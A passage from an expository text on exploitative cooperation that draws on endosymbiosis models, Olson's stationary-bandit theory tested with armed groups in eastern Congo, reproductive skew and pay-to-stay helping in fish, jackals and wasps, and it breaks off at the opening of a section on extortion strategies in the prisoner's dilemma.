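death rate when free = original death rate × e^(10 × (change in leakage)²)

Reducing leakage by 0.1 raises the death rate by about 11%, and a reduction of 0.3 makes the death rate about two and a half times as high. The first reductions still benefit victims, because victims often end up joined and then keep more of their resources. As the death rate climbs, further reductions stop being beneficial before leakage reaches zero, so exploitation continues. By this time free victims die faster than they reproduce, so only joined victims add to the species' numbers. A victim whose offspring are born joined then leaves more descendants than one whose offspring are born free. Selection favours joint births in both species, and in the simulation all the offspring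 of joined victims are eventually born joined.

The simulation gave these population sizes:

| | Exploiter | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Before evolution, partner absent | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Before evolution, partner present | 7,001 | 1,154 |
| After evolution, partner present | 5,482 | 2,531 |
| After evolution, partner absent | 4,500 | 212 |

The victim's population was 4,500 before it met the exploiter and 2,531 after evolution. Removing the exploiter at that point would cut the population to 212, so an ecologist who did this might conclude that the victim benefits from the partnership. Law and Dieckmann call this dependence without benefit, because the victim now does better by staying but has 44% fewer members than before it met the exploiter. It cannot easily return to its earlier state, because victims are now born joined to their partners, and one that dropped its defences would lose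 more to its partner from birth.

The trap works only if the victim's defences burden it all the time. Law and Dieckmann point out that a victim would avoid this burden altogether if it could switch its defences on after capture and off again when free.

Sørensen and colleagues compare their result with an experiment by Kwang Jeon, in which bacteria infected a culture of amoebae. Here the exploiter was the smaller partner. The bacteria at first slowed the amoebae's growth and killed some of them. After five years the infected amoebae grew normally, but they now needed the bacteria. Before the infection, 93% of amoeba clones were viable. Afterwards, 82% were viable with bacteria and 7% without. Sørensen and colleagues describe the outcome as a mutualism, although the amoebae had gained nothing compared with their viability before the infection.

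*Chlorella* fits the model less well. In four of the five pairings that Minter and colleagues tested, the algae could still grow alone, but three of the five hosts could not sustain themselves without algae. Minter and colleagues suggest that algae retain the ability to live free because captivity harms them, while hosts are under less pressure to do so. Time in the laboratory may also explain the difference, since the two pairings in which both partners could live apart came from the wild in 2006 and 2010, while two of the dependent ones dated from 1990 and 1995.

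### How such partnerships begin

Many partnerships that now benefit the host seem to have begun with one side exploiting the other. Sørensen and colleagues report a study that used family trees of bacteria to infer the origins of 42 beneficial symbionts, bacteria that live in close association with a host and help it. It classed 32 as former parasites and nine as mutualists from the start, with one unclear. In the 32 cases, the smaller partner was the exploiter and became less harmful, as happens when selection lowers virulence. The study provides little evidence about how often hosts capture and exploit the smaller partner.

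Capture has an advantage as a starting point because it requires only that the host benefits and can enforce the arrangement. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024) make this argument in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, and propose that mutations which help the captive inside the host often harm it outside. If so, a captive can lose its independence quickly, without the burdensome defences of Law and Dieckmann's model and long before unused genes decay. In one of their examples, researchers replaced the gut bacteria that a stinkbug needs with laboratory *E. coli*. Within two years the *E. coli* had evolved into a useful partner, and a single mutation was enough to do this. The evolved bacteria grew less well on their own.

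Sørensen and colleagues describe a sealed culture that ran for more than five years and contained an alga, a bacterium and a single-celled predator. The alga split into two types, one living inside the predator and one outside. The free-living type outcompeted captive algae that escaped, so leaving the host had become a worse option simply because other algae had become better at living free.

Souza and colleagues review mathematical models of several steps in this process. In one, researchers paired computer models of bacterial metabolism at random, placing one bacterium inside the other. More than half of the pairs could survive, but very few grew faster than the two had separately, which suggests that most viable combinations bring no immediate benefit. In a second model, symbionts were more likely to lose the ability to live outside a host when meetings with hosts were both rare and costly.

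In a third model, symbionts evolved to limit their own numbers only when both they and their hosts gained enough from the partnership. If hosts with symbionts do much better, they displace hosts without them, and a symbiont that leaves has no empty host to move to. Its descendants then depend on the host they are already in, so overgrowing that host does them more harm.

### Why the host does not digest all its algae

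A host can kill any of its algae by restoring digestion in their compartments. Digesting many at once may harm the host, because it releases algal RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions. In a defence called RNA interference, cells cut RNA into short pieces and use them to find and destroy matching RNA. Jenkins, Maguire and colleagues (2021) showed in *Emergent RNA–RNA interactions can promote stability in a facultative phototrophic endosymbiosis* that pieces of algal RNA can match the host's own RNA closely enough to interfere with it, which slows the host's growth. Jenkins's thesis, *Using RNA interference to investigate cell-cell interactions in a nascent phototrophic endosymbiosis*, explains that this could stabilise the partnership because a host that gets rid of its algae does worse for a time than sister cells that keep theirs.

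This harm need not be an evolved adaptation, because it arises wherever host and algal genes are similar enough. Jenkins told Quanta Magazine (2021) that if the mechanism holds in other organisms, it could appear without thousands of years of coevolution.

The RNA penalty does not protect individual algae from digestion. Okada and colleagues starved hosts in the light, and algal numbers stayed constant because births and deaths balanced. They timed the light so that the algae divided at night, then counted those that were dividing. From these counts they estimated that, without deaths, algal numbers would have grown by 15.9% a day early in the experiment and 5.5% later on, or by 7.3% and 3.4% in water without nitrogen. The hosts were eating the surplus, digesting up to 3.8% of their algae at any one time.

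Hosts with plenty of bacteria to eat also digested some algae, though fewer than starved hosts did. Okada and colleagues began each culture with a single host in its own well and checked that no hosts died, to rule out hosts picking up algae from dead neighbours.

The host keeps some of its algae alive by digesting others. In water without nitrogen, the remaining algae can grow only on the nitrogen that the host recovers from those it digests. Hosts in the light leaked almost none of this nitrogen into the water until they were close to death. This recycling kept both partners alive for up to five weeks, whereas starved hosts without algae were all dead by day 17.

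The keep-or-kill comparison therefore applies to the stock of algae as well as to each alga. Suppose a host has 400 algae, and their number grows by 5% a day. The host can digest 20 a day indefinitely. If it digests 40 a day, the stock halves in about eight days and runs out in about two weeks, leaving the host without their sugar.

In darkness, the host has less reason to keep its algae, because they will make no sugar unless the light returns. Okada and colleagues found that starved hosts in the dark were digesting up to 32.7% of their algae at one time. This kept the hosts alive until about day 21, a few days longer than hosts without algae. Any RNA-related harm was not enough to stop them from using up their algae.

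### Corals and other hosts

Corals also live on captive algae. According to Sørensen and colleagues, the algae pass about 95% of the products of photosynthesis to the coral, and the coral keeps them short of nitrogen. Free algae double every 3 days, but those inside a coral double only every 70 to 100 days. This gap overstates how much captivity harms the algae if free algae also die much faster, because growth rates measured in culture leave out most of the dangers of the open sea.

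Corals also digest their algae, at 1–6% a day depending on the species, which is about as fast as the algae divide. But they are less able than *P. bursaria* to avoid consuming algae faster than the algae reproduce. Okada and colleagues cite a study in which corals without prey, in water lacking nitrogen and phosphorus, consumed all their algae and turned white, even in the light.

Some planktonic foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells, keep algae for much of their lives, then digest them all just before reproducing, when they have lost the spines they use to catch food.

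## Armed groups that tax villages in eastern Congo

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have taxed and guarded villages they expected to keep and plundered those they could not hold. Similarly, a starved *Paramecium* kept in the dark eats the algae it would otherwise live off. However, the armed groups' behaviour comes from strategic choice and learning, not genetic evolution. Commanders form expectations, learn from experience and copy one another, so a group can change its behaviour within months.

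### Why a bandit might settle down

The economist Mancur Olson set out the logic of that choice in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He recalls that the idea came to him while he was reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang heavily taxed the people in his territory and kept much of the money. Yet most of them apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated.

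A roving bandit takes everything he can, because he will not be there for the next harvest. People who expect such raids have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit controls a territory and expects to keep it, so he takes a regular share as tax and leaves people enough to make work worthwhile. He also keeps other thieves out, forbids the killing of taxpayers, and pays for public goods if they raise taxable income enough. Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and the roving bandit to a wolf. He thought such rule began with farming, because a captive in a hunter-gatherer band could not produce enough to repay the cost of guarding.

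Suppose a village produces 100(1 − *t*) each season, where *t* is the tax rate. The ruler's revenue is then 100*t*(1 − *t*).

| Tax rate | Output | Tax revenue | Left to the villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue peaks at 25, when the tax rate is 50%. A selfish ruler raises the tax no further, but the villagers have only a quarter of what they would have without him.

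A surprise raid on an untaxed village takes all 100 but ends production. Taxing the village therefore yields more only if the group expects to collect for more than four seasons. In the keep-or-kill comparison, this means the group must have a better than 75% chance of still holding the village after each season.

The ruler's share also determines how much he spends on the village. At a tax rate of 50% he receives half of any extra output, so he pays for protection only while each unit he spends adds at least two units of output, although the villagers would gain from more protection. Olson argues that rulers who earn part of their income from ordinary production tax less, because they bear more of the damage taxes do. If the ruling group in this example also earned a third of what was left after tax, its best tax rate would be 25%.

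All of this depends on how long the ruler expects to last. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. He can promise not to, but no court can enforce the promise, so his subjects invest less than they would if they trusted him. Olson concludes that people have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king".

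### Where armed groups settled

Eastern Congo offers a rare chance to test the argument. Since the 1990s the central government has lost control of large areas to rebels and local militias, and units of its own army have run protection rackets there. Some groups closely resemble small states. In September 2017 one of them, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It counted each village's population, issued tax tokens, and charged businesses 10% of their turnover, a rate it had set to compete with the government's.

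In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) examined whether armed groups settle where there is more to tax. His surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mines, year by year from 1995. They spent a week in each village. They trained elders and people from the mining trade to compile its history, interviewed six to eight households in private, and then compared the accounts. The data therefore depend on people's memories, in some cases of events more than 15 years earlier.

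The test relied on two price shocks that began far from Congo. In 2000, Sony's plans for the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in one of the console's components. The price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram, then collapsed by the end of the year. Gold prices rose after 2006 as investors looked for a safe investment, and by 2012 they were up to six times as high as before.

Coltan is harder for miners to hide than gold. A coltan miner digs out about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry the ore away on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so armed men at a roadblock can see it and take a share. A gold miner typically produces no more than ten grams a day and can hide the gold by swallowing it.

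The table converts Sánchez de la Sierra's estimates into the percentage-point effect of a doubling of the US price. He used US prices because armed groups in Congo could influence local prices.

| Chance in a given year that an armed group… | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| controls the mine | +5 | no clear effect |
| taxes output leaving the mine | +4 | no clear effect |
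| provides security at the mine | +4 | no clear effect |
| controls the village | no clear effect | +8 |
| provides security in the village | no clear effect | +10 |
| attacks the mine or village | +14 | no clear effect |

When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines, mostly at those near the airstrips from which traders fly the ore out. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families live and spend the income. They taxed food markets and set up tax offices in these villages, and charged for permission to work at the mines. These effects are modest, but they fit the theory in some detail, since each kind of tax appeared where it was practical to collect.

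A richer mine is a better place to settle, but it is also more worth fighting over, as the last row of the table shows. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 for gold areas. A group that expects a rival to drive it out has a shorter horizon and more reason to plunder. A price rise therefore encourages both settling and plundering, so it can't be used to measure the effect of the horizon alone.

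### What rebels did when they could no longer tax

A military operation in 2009 provided a better test. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka, Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when the Congolese army drove a rebel group out of villages it had been taxing. This tests Olson's theory in reverse, because a settled bandit can no longer expect to keep taxing the same villages.

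The rebels belonged to the FDLR, a group that grew out of the Rwandan forces and militias behind the 1994 genocide. From 2005 its fighters controlled most of Basile, a remote district of about 3,100 square kilometres in South Kivu province. They had weak ties to the local population, so any restraint they showed was unlikely to come from goodwill. They collected a poll tax in 94% of their villages and road tolls in 83%, and they ran courts. The average household paid them about $65 a year, which Henn and colleagues estimate was 7–11% of its income. In a given year, armed groups of any kind attacked 6% of these villages, half the rate elsewhere.

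In March 2009 about 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops began an operation called Kimia II against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The FDLR left the Basile villages without a fight and by 2011 had lost 90% of them. But the army was spread too thinly to guard the villages it had taken. The rebels camped in the forest nearby and could still enter a village at night, though they could no longer stay there to collect taxes.

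Henn and colleagues compared the villages that the FDLR had controlled with others in the region, before and after the operation. The government had launched it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so it was probably not a response to events in Basile. Before the operation, the FDLR attacked about 7% of its own villages each year. The operation raised that figure by 24 percentage points, and the increase lasted four to five years.

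Most of these attacks were for theft. Raids to steal goods rose by 22 points and attacks to punish villagers by 4, while attempts to retake territory did not increase. Villagers reported these motives, but former fighters gave similar accounts. Twenty-two of them described 51 attacks, 42 of which were for plunder. The raiders used informers to find out who was wealthy, and richer households suffered most.

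A raid took goods worth $5,465 on average, while taxing a village brought in $17,902 a year, or about $1,490 a month. Taxing therefore brought in more than a single raid after 3.7 months. This is much sooner than the four seasons in the worked example, because real raiders cannot take everything. They often had about half an hour and kidnapped villagers to carry the goods.

The figure of 3.7 months assumes that a group could collect no more taxes from a village after raiding it. Henn and colleagues found that a raid permanently reduced the assets of the households it hit, but a group that stayed could still have taxed the other households. If a raid cut later revenue by only half, the threshold would be a little over seven months. In either case, a group that expected to stay for a year would have lost by raiding.

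The rebels may instead have stolen because they had become poor. Several former fighters said so, and one, interviewed in the paper's online appendix, called pillage the only means of survival left to them. Henn and colleagues reply that poverty should have led to more raids everywhere, whereas attacks rose only in villages where the FDLR now rarely collected taxes. This supports Olson, though not conclusively, because the operation took away the rebels' income and their hold on the villages at the same time. Other interviewees mentioned time horizons directly. One villager said of groups that prefer to pillage that "they know they cannot stay".

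### Whether the protection was worth having

The villagers paid less after the FDLR left, even counting what raiders stole, but they were in much greater danger.

| Per year | Before the operation | Change due to the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Villages with sexual violence | 4% | +12 points |
| Villages with plundering | 7% | +20 points |
| Villages with kidnapping | 6% | +23 points |
| Taxes paid per household | $67 | −$27 |
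| Goods stolen per household | $0.50 | +$3.50 |

Army officers now collected most of the remaining taxes, also illegally. Whether the villagers were better off under the FDLR depends on whether about $24 a year per household was worth the additional rapes, kidnappings and thefts. Probably few would have accepted that exchange.

Much of the protection the FDLR sold, though, was protection from the FDLR itself. After it left, the new danger to these villages came from its own fighters. Attacks by other armed groups did not rise, though the army may have kept those groups away. Villagers also told the researchers that while FDLR fighters were guarding Basile villages, they raided others far away and brought back cows, goats and clothes. The fate of unprotected villages probably helps explain why some chiefs had asked the FDLR for guards. The same group was stationary in one place and roving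 in another, so Olson's two types describe a bandit's relationship with a village rather than a kind of bandit.

Whether protection benefits villagers therefore depends on what it is compared with, as it did for the worker whose employer had fenced off the common land. Paying the FDLR was safer than being raided by an FDLR that had lost its tax base, so the partnership meets the participation condition and is exploitative cooperation. Villagers would still have been better off if Basile had had no armed groups.

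Taxation itself also involved violence. Villagers said that people who did not pay could be jailed or beaten, and one said that refusing a tax could lead to a pillage. A low rate of attacks may partly reflect how well such threats worked. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State* (2021), villagers considered security effective in 22% of the FDLR's villages, compared with 38% of the others, even though attacks were half as common in the FDLR's villages.

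Who rules a village seems to matter, as well as how long he expects to stay. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving into a village. Villages under a militia or a unit of the Congolese army scored higher than villages with no armed group in control, by 0.24 and 0.32 standard deviations respectively. Villages under outside groups such as the FDLR did no better. Armed groups may choose villages that are already doing well, so he also estimated the effect using a peace agreement that led many groups to withdraw. He again found a gain under militias and no clear gain under outside groups.

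Olson's point about rulers who share in local production does not explain the difference well. Village militias had the closest ties to the people they taxed, and households considered them legitimate in 75% of cases. Yet the gain came mainly from regional militias, which households considered legitimate in only 20% of cases. Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that village militias were too weak to protect anyone effectively. A ruler needs the strength to keep rivals out as well as a reason to care about the village's output.

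A more basic objection is that rulers may not be trying to maximise revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are much better than roving ones, citing Stalin and Mao as examples. Olson's ruler may waste his revenue on armies and palaces, but he does not knowingly ruin the economy that supplies it. Stalin and Mao held power for decades, so a short horizon does not easily explain the destruction they caused. A long horizon restrains a ruler only to the extent that he wants the future income. The Congo evidence does not answer this objection, because it concerns groups that lived off what they took.

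### Ending the arrangement by agreement

Henn and colleagues also studied the Sun City agreement, which the government negotiated and which ended the Second Congo War in the early 2000s. Several armed groups gave up territory in return for positions in the state and the army, and the share of affected villages they held fell from 90% to less than 10% within three years. The share of these villages that suffered attacks also fell, from 30% to less than 10%, whereas violence rose after Kimia II. The agreement gave the groups' members income to replace the taxes, while Kimia II left the FDLR with raids as its only source of income.

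In the years after the agreement, however, the number of armed groups in eastern Congo grew, and mutinies in the army became common. Some of the new groups openly demanded government posts, which suggests they had learned that rebellion could earn them a place in the state. Other events may also have contributed, and the comparison with Kimia II is loose because the two cases involved different groups at different times. But the problem follows from Olson's own reasoning about promises, since a government that buys out one group of bandits cannot credibly promise never to buy out another.

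## Subordinate animals that pay to stay in a group

In many animal groups, one pair or one female does most of the breeding, while the other adults breed little or not at all. Some of these other adults dig, forage or guard the breeders' young in exchange for staying in the group.

Subordinates benefit from staying in different ways. In *Neolamprologus pulcher*, a cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika, they mainly gain safety. In *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, Naef and Taborsky (2020) note that subordinates cannot survive without shelters and watchful companions. Subordinate clown anemonefish gain a chance to breed. When the breeding female dies, her mate changes sex and replaces her, and the largest non-breeder becomes the new breeding male. Golden jackals in the Serengeti help raise their relatives' pups. In *Reproductive options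 in cooperatively breeding golden jackals (Canis aureus)*, Moehlman and Hofer (2025) found that a pair without help raised an average of 1.17 pups a year, and estimated that one helper, usually an older sibling of the pups, added another 0.58.

Selection can favour helping relatives because they carry copies of the same genes. Relatedness, written *r*, is the chance that a gene copy in one individual is also present in another through recent common descent. In most animals it is 0.5 between parent and offspring or between full siblings, 0.25 between half-siblings, and 0 between unrelated individuals. According to W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours an action if the change in the actor's own number of offspring, plus *r* times the change in the other animal's, is greater than zero.

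### The smallest share that keeps a subordinate

Biologists call the inequality of breeding within a group reproductive skew. In concession models of skew, the dominant decides who breeds and gives the subordinate only enough to stop it leaving. Buston, Reeve and colleagues (2007), in *Reproductive skew and the evolution of group dissolution tactics*, derive this minimum from Hamilton's rule. Suppose a dominant alone produces 1 unit of offspring, a subordinate alone produces *x*, and the two together produce *k*, of which the subordinate gets a share *p*. Counting the other animal's offspring at a weight of *r*, the subordinate's two options are worth:

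- staying: *pk* + *r*(1 − *p*)*k*
- leaving: *x* + *r*

The subordinate stays if the first is at least as large as the second, which is the participation condition with kinship included. Setting them equal and solving for *p* gives the smallest sufficient share:

*p* = [*x* − *r*(*k* − 1)] ÷ [*k*(1 − *r*)]

With *r* = 0, *k* = 1.6 and *x* = 0.4, the share is 0.4 ÷ 1.6, or 25%. The subordinate produces 0.4, the same as it would alone, and the dominant produces 1.2 instead of 1. The dominant gets the whole surplus of 0.2, so this is an extreme case of exploitative cooperation. If the subordinate's prospects outside the group improve and *x* rises to 0.6, it needs a share of 37.5%. The dominant is then left with 1 and gains nothing from the group. If *x* rises any further, the two are better off apart.

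A subordinate will stay with a relative for a smaller share, because leaving would also deprive the relative of offspring. A dominant can therefore take more from its kin than from a stranger. If *r* is 0.5 in the first example, the minimum share falls to 12.5%. If *x* is also 0.3 or lower, the subordinate stays without breeding at all.

One observation from an orchid bee fits this idea. According to *Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees* (2016), unrelated subordinates produced 53% of the offspring, compared with 28% for daughters of the dominant and 22% for her sisters. But such a pattern can have other causes. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* points out that youth, inexperience or poor condition can make breeding unrewarding whatever the dominant does, and daughters are younger than their mothers.

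### How much a subordinate can take

Johnstone and Cant (1999), in *Reproductive skew and the threat of eviction*, questioned whether dominants have this much control. In their restraint model the subordinate takes as much as it can without provoking the dominant to evict it. The same reasoning gives the smallest share that the dominant will accept:

dominant's minimum = [1 − *r*(*k* − *x*)] ÷ [*k*(1 − *r*)]

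For the unrelated pair with *k* = 1.6, this is 62.5%, so the subordinate can take up to 37.5%, assuming the dominant loses nothing by evicting it. In the table, *k* stays at 1.6 and *x* at 0.4 while relatedness varies.

| Relatedness | Least that keeps the subordinate | Most it can take before eviction pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% |

Kinship widens the range in both directions, because each animal loses something when its relative loses offspring. A subordinate's share should therefore fall with relatedness if the dominant controls breeding, and rise with it if the subordinate does. Researchers had treated this difference as a way to decide between the two models. Buston and colleagues argue that the models agree when both are stated in terms of the animal that controls the division. That animal's share rises with relatedness and with the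 group's output, and falls as prospects outside the group improve. This removes the contradiction, but a field biologist now has to know which animal is in control before using the theory to predict the subordinate's share. It is also possible that neither animal is in control. In tug-of-war models, both compete for breeding, and the effort they spend competing lowers the group's total output.

### Threats that rarely need carrying out

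The two limits act as threats to leave and to evict. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, uses a principle from economics to explain when these threats matter. An outside option affects the division only if it would be better than the current terms. Suppose the unrelated subordinate above already gets 30%. Neither animal would gain by breaking up the group, so neither threat is credible. But if the dominant cuts the subordinate's share from 25% to 24% and the subordinate leaves, the dominant's output drops from about 1.2 to 1. Both animals do best to stop short of the limit, so threats can shape a group even when observers almost never see an eviction.

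Researchers can reveal the threat of eviction by making a subordinate break the group's rules. Cant describes experiments on a coral-dwelling goby whose groups form a queue ordered by size. When researchers paired fish in the laboratory, the larger one tolerated a much smaller companion but evicted one that was closer to its own size than is normal in the wild. In intact groups, subordinates stopped eating as they approached the size that would trigger eviction.

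In *Ecological and social constraints combine to promote evolution of non-breeding strategies* (2020), Branconi, Barbasch and colleagues tested both limits in clown anemonefish on reefs in Papua New Guinea. Each sea anemone houses a breeding pair and a few unrelated non-breeders, each about 80% of the size of the fish ranked above it. They placed a second anemone half a metre from each of 32 groups for two days. Half of these added anemones were empty and half contained a breeding male without a mate. Only one of the 32 top-ranking non-breeders moved.

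The researchers then put the non-breeders into the second anemone. Of the 32, 22 went home from half a metre away, but none did from 5 metres. Anemones on these reefs are usually tens of metres apart, so the danger of the journey is probably enough to keep a fish where it is. Danger is unlikely to be the only reason, since 31 fish ignored an opening half a metre away and most of those moved there came back. They may have valued their home anemone, or a settled place in its queue, more than an earlier chance to breed.

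To test the threat of eviction, the team removed the top non-breeder from 16 groups and introduced strangers in its place, one at a time. Residents evicted 3 of the 16 newcomers below 80% of the breeding male's size and 12 of the 16 above it. Eight of the 15 evicted fish vanished from the reef, which suggests that growing too large is dangerous for a subordinate. Branconi and colleagues conclude that non-breeders fight for a breeding place when they have a better chance of winning. However, they inferred fights from evictions, so the experiment is better evidence that residents expel large rivals.

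Eviction is a much weaker deterrent in some mammals. Dominant meerkats drive out subordinate females and let them return after the dominant has given birth, yet subordinates still breed fairly often. In *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010) found that dominant female banded mongooses lose offspring when subordinates breed, and respond by evicting the breeding subordinates in groups. They found no evidence that subordinates refrain from breeding to avoid eviction. Cant suggests two reasons. Dominants sometimes evict females that were not breeding, so restraint does not guarantee safety, and an evicted female can often return, especially if she aborts her litter. A goby that has grown too large, by contrast, cannot shrink again.

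### Punishment for idle helpers

Subordinates may also help in order to stay in the group. Under the pay-to-stay hypothesis, dominants punish or evict helpers that do too little, and helping placates them. In an early field experiment on *N. pulcher*, researchers removed helpers for four to six hours. Cant reports that the groups attacked or evicted them on their return, and that those allowed to stay worked harder. But the attacks may not have been a response to the lost help, because a fish that has been away may have to fight for its old rank anyway.

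To separate the two explanations, Naef and Taborsky set up 24 laboratory groups, each with a breeding pair and one smaller female helper. They partly filled the breeding shelter with sand, which these fish dig out, and put an egg-eating fish in a neighbouring compartment. For 12 minutes a clear partition kept the helper in its own part of the territory, where it could still interact with the breeders. Blocking the helper's entrance to the shelter prevented digging, and blocking its view of the egg-eater prevented defence. Each group went through four treatments, in which the researchers prevented digging, defence, both or neither.

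After the researchers removed the partitions, breeders were about 50% more aggressive for the first six minutes towards helpers that had been unable to dig. Over the full 12 minutes the increase was 30%, which could be due to chance. Breeders were no more aggressive towards helpers that had been unable to defend, although these helpers then defended about 50% more than usual. The breeders had no eggs or young at the time, so they may not have needed the defence. When the researchers repeated the procedure with half the groups, without sand or an egg-eater, the partitions had no effect, so the breeders were probably reacting to the undone work.

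The punished helpers became more submissive but did not dig more. Naef and Taborsky suggest the breeders may have kept them out of the shelter. The experiment is good evidence that idleness provokes punishment, but it does not establish that punishment makes helpers work more.

Cichlid helpers are sometimes related to the breeders, so they may also help because of kinship. Gaffney, Bartlett and Rueger (2026), in *Pay-to-stay drives the evolution of helping independent of kin selection*, avoided this complication by studying three species of anemonefish that live in groups of unrelated fish. They held the top non-breeder in a clear box beside its anemone for about 25 minutes, so it could not tend the anemone or chase intruders, and then filmed the group. As a control, they caught the same fish on another day and released it at once. The table compares behaviour after confinement with undisturbed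 behaviour.

| Species | Groups | Aggression towards the fish | What the fish did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amphiprion percula* | 12 | About doubled, if it was close in size to the fish above it | More submissive displays, if close in size |
| *A. perideraion* | 12 | Rose by about 78% | More submissive displays, if close in size |
| *A. clarkii* | 6 | No clear change | Tended the anemone about 2.7 times as much |

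Staying small may itself be enough for a non-breeder to be tolerated, which would explain why *A. percula* breeders did not punish the smaller non-breeders. Kinship cannot account for any of these responses. But the control fish spent no time in a box, so the breeders may have been reacting to the confinement rather than to the missing work, a problem that Naef and Taborsky had designed their experiment to avoid. It is also unclear how much the breeders gain, because nobody has measured how a well-tended anemone affects the number of offspring they produce. *No evidence for kin selection as an explanation for social group formation* (2025) describes their tolerance of non-breeders as not yet fully understood.

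### When there is somewhere else to go

If subordinates help in order to be allowed to stay in a group, they should help less when they have better alternatives. Grinsted and Field (2017) tested this in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, studying nests along cactus hedges in southern Spain. On each nest, one female lays most or all of the eggs, while the others forage for her larvae. Foraging is dangerous, so a subordinate that does less of it has a better chance of living to inherit the nest.

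They first checked that the wasps had alternatives. They removed 66 nests and released one wasp from each, either a recent joiner or a low-ranking subordinate. At least 41 of these wasps joined another nest or founded one with partners, and only two nested alone.

The main experiment measured foraging on 43 intact nests in nine stretches of hedge. In three stretches, the researchers removed between half and three-quarters of the nests and all their wasps, which freed nest sites. In another three, they removed nests in the same way but released one wasp from each, which also supplied potential partners. The last three were controls. Subordinates foraged significantly less where both sites and partners were available than in the control stretches. Freeing sites alone had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, which makes sense if a wasp nesting alone usually fails.

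Removing nests also removes competitors for prey, which might have changed how much the wasps foraged. Grinsted and Field respond that both kinds of removal thinned out the nests equally, yet foraging fell further where there were new partners. The wasps also brought back less food, whereas easier hunting should have let them bring back the same amount with less effort. With only three stretches per treatment, local differences could still have contributed to the result.

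Cichlids respond similarly. Cant reports that laboratory helpers reduced their effort when researchers gave them the option to breed independently. According to Grinsted and Field, the larger helpers in that experiment, which were closer to breeding for themselves, also became less submissive.

Models can easily underestimate *x* because they usually treat it as the output of a subordinate breeding alone. Grinsted and Field (2017), in *Biological markets in cooperative breeders*, found that a wasp could do about as well in other nests as in the one it had chosen, and far better than by nesting alone. Groups also could not easily replace joiners that the researchers removed. A dominant wasp that demands too much may therefore lose a helper to a neighbour and struggle to replace it.

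### Failed tests and the replies to them

There is much better evidence that outside options change how much subordinates work than that they change how much subordinates breed, which is what skew models set out to explain. When Cant reviewed the subject, two experiments, one in a social bee and one in *N. pulcher*, had altered outside options and measured the division of breeding. Neither found an effect. Other researchers had reduced the number of young that subordinate males fathered. If fathering young was what kept the males in the group, they should have left, but they stayed. Cant also found very little support for pay-to-stay outside fish, though few researchers had tested it by manipulating how much helpers work.

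Buston and colleagues object that the cichlid experiment changed only the supply of breeding sites, which is one part of what a departing fish can expect. In other experiments, how readily fish of the same species left home depended on breeding vacancies and the risk of predation. Cant's principle suggests another defence, that a modest improvement in a subordinate's outside option should not alter its share if it already gets more than its minimum. *A biological employment model of reproductive inequality* describes dominants that choose to give subordinates more than their outside options require. These replies are reasonable, but together they can explain away almost any negative result. A convincing test would have to measure both animals' alternatives and show beforehand that the division was close to one of the limits.

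The biologist Hanna Kokko raised a more basic difficulty, which is that the models are evolutionarily stable only if animals respond to local conditions as they change. If every dominant always gave subordinates exactly the minimum needed to keep them, subordinates would gain nothing from being able to detect a bad offer and leave. Selection would not maintain that ability, and without it, dominants could stop giving anything. Buston and colleagues accept this point but cite evidence that fish do adjust their growth, aggression and movements to the companions and vacancies around them.

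Wild jackals provided a test of the formula because a disease changed subordinates' chances of breeding on their own. Canine parvovirus, which kills pups, probably reached the Serengeti in about 1985. With fewer young jackals competing for territories, Moehlman and Hofer estimate that *x* rose from 0.13 to 0.42. They put *k* at about 1.5 and *r* at 0.5, so a subordinate should help without breeding only while *x* is below about 0.25. The formula therefore predicts that dominants had to offer subordinates about 23% of the breeding after the virus arrived. Yet some subordinates went on helping without breeding, though only two litters in those years had helpers. Over the whole study, parents also tolerated seven grown offspring that the researchers never saw feeding the pups.

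Moehlman and Hofer conclude that the dominants won the conflict because they had more to lose from a subordinate breeding than the subordinate had to gain. But there may have been little conflict. With *r* = 0.5, the formula values a new sibling half as much as the subordinate's own pup, although a subordinate is as closely related to a full sibling as to its own pup. When Moehlman and Hofer compared the options directly, they weighted siblings and pups equally, and helping still scored higher than leaving after the virus arrived, at 0.29 to 0.25.

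## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Dominant fish and jackals start in a stronger position than their subordinates. Extortion strategies can produce an equally lopsided division between two players with identical options, by holding one player's surplus at a fixed multiple of the other's. William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described these strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), when game theorists generally assumed that no simple rule could enforce an unfair division in this game.

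### Strategies that remember one round

In Press and Dyson's main example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. As in the donation game, defecting earns more in any single round.

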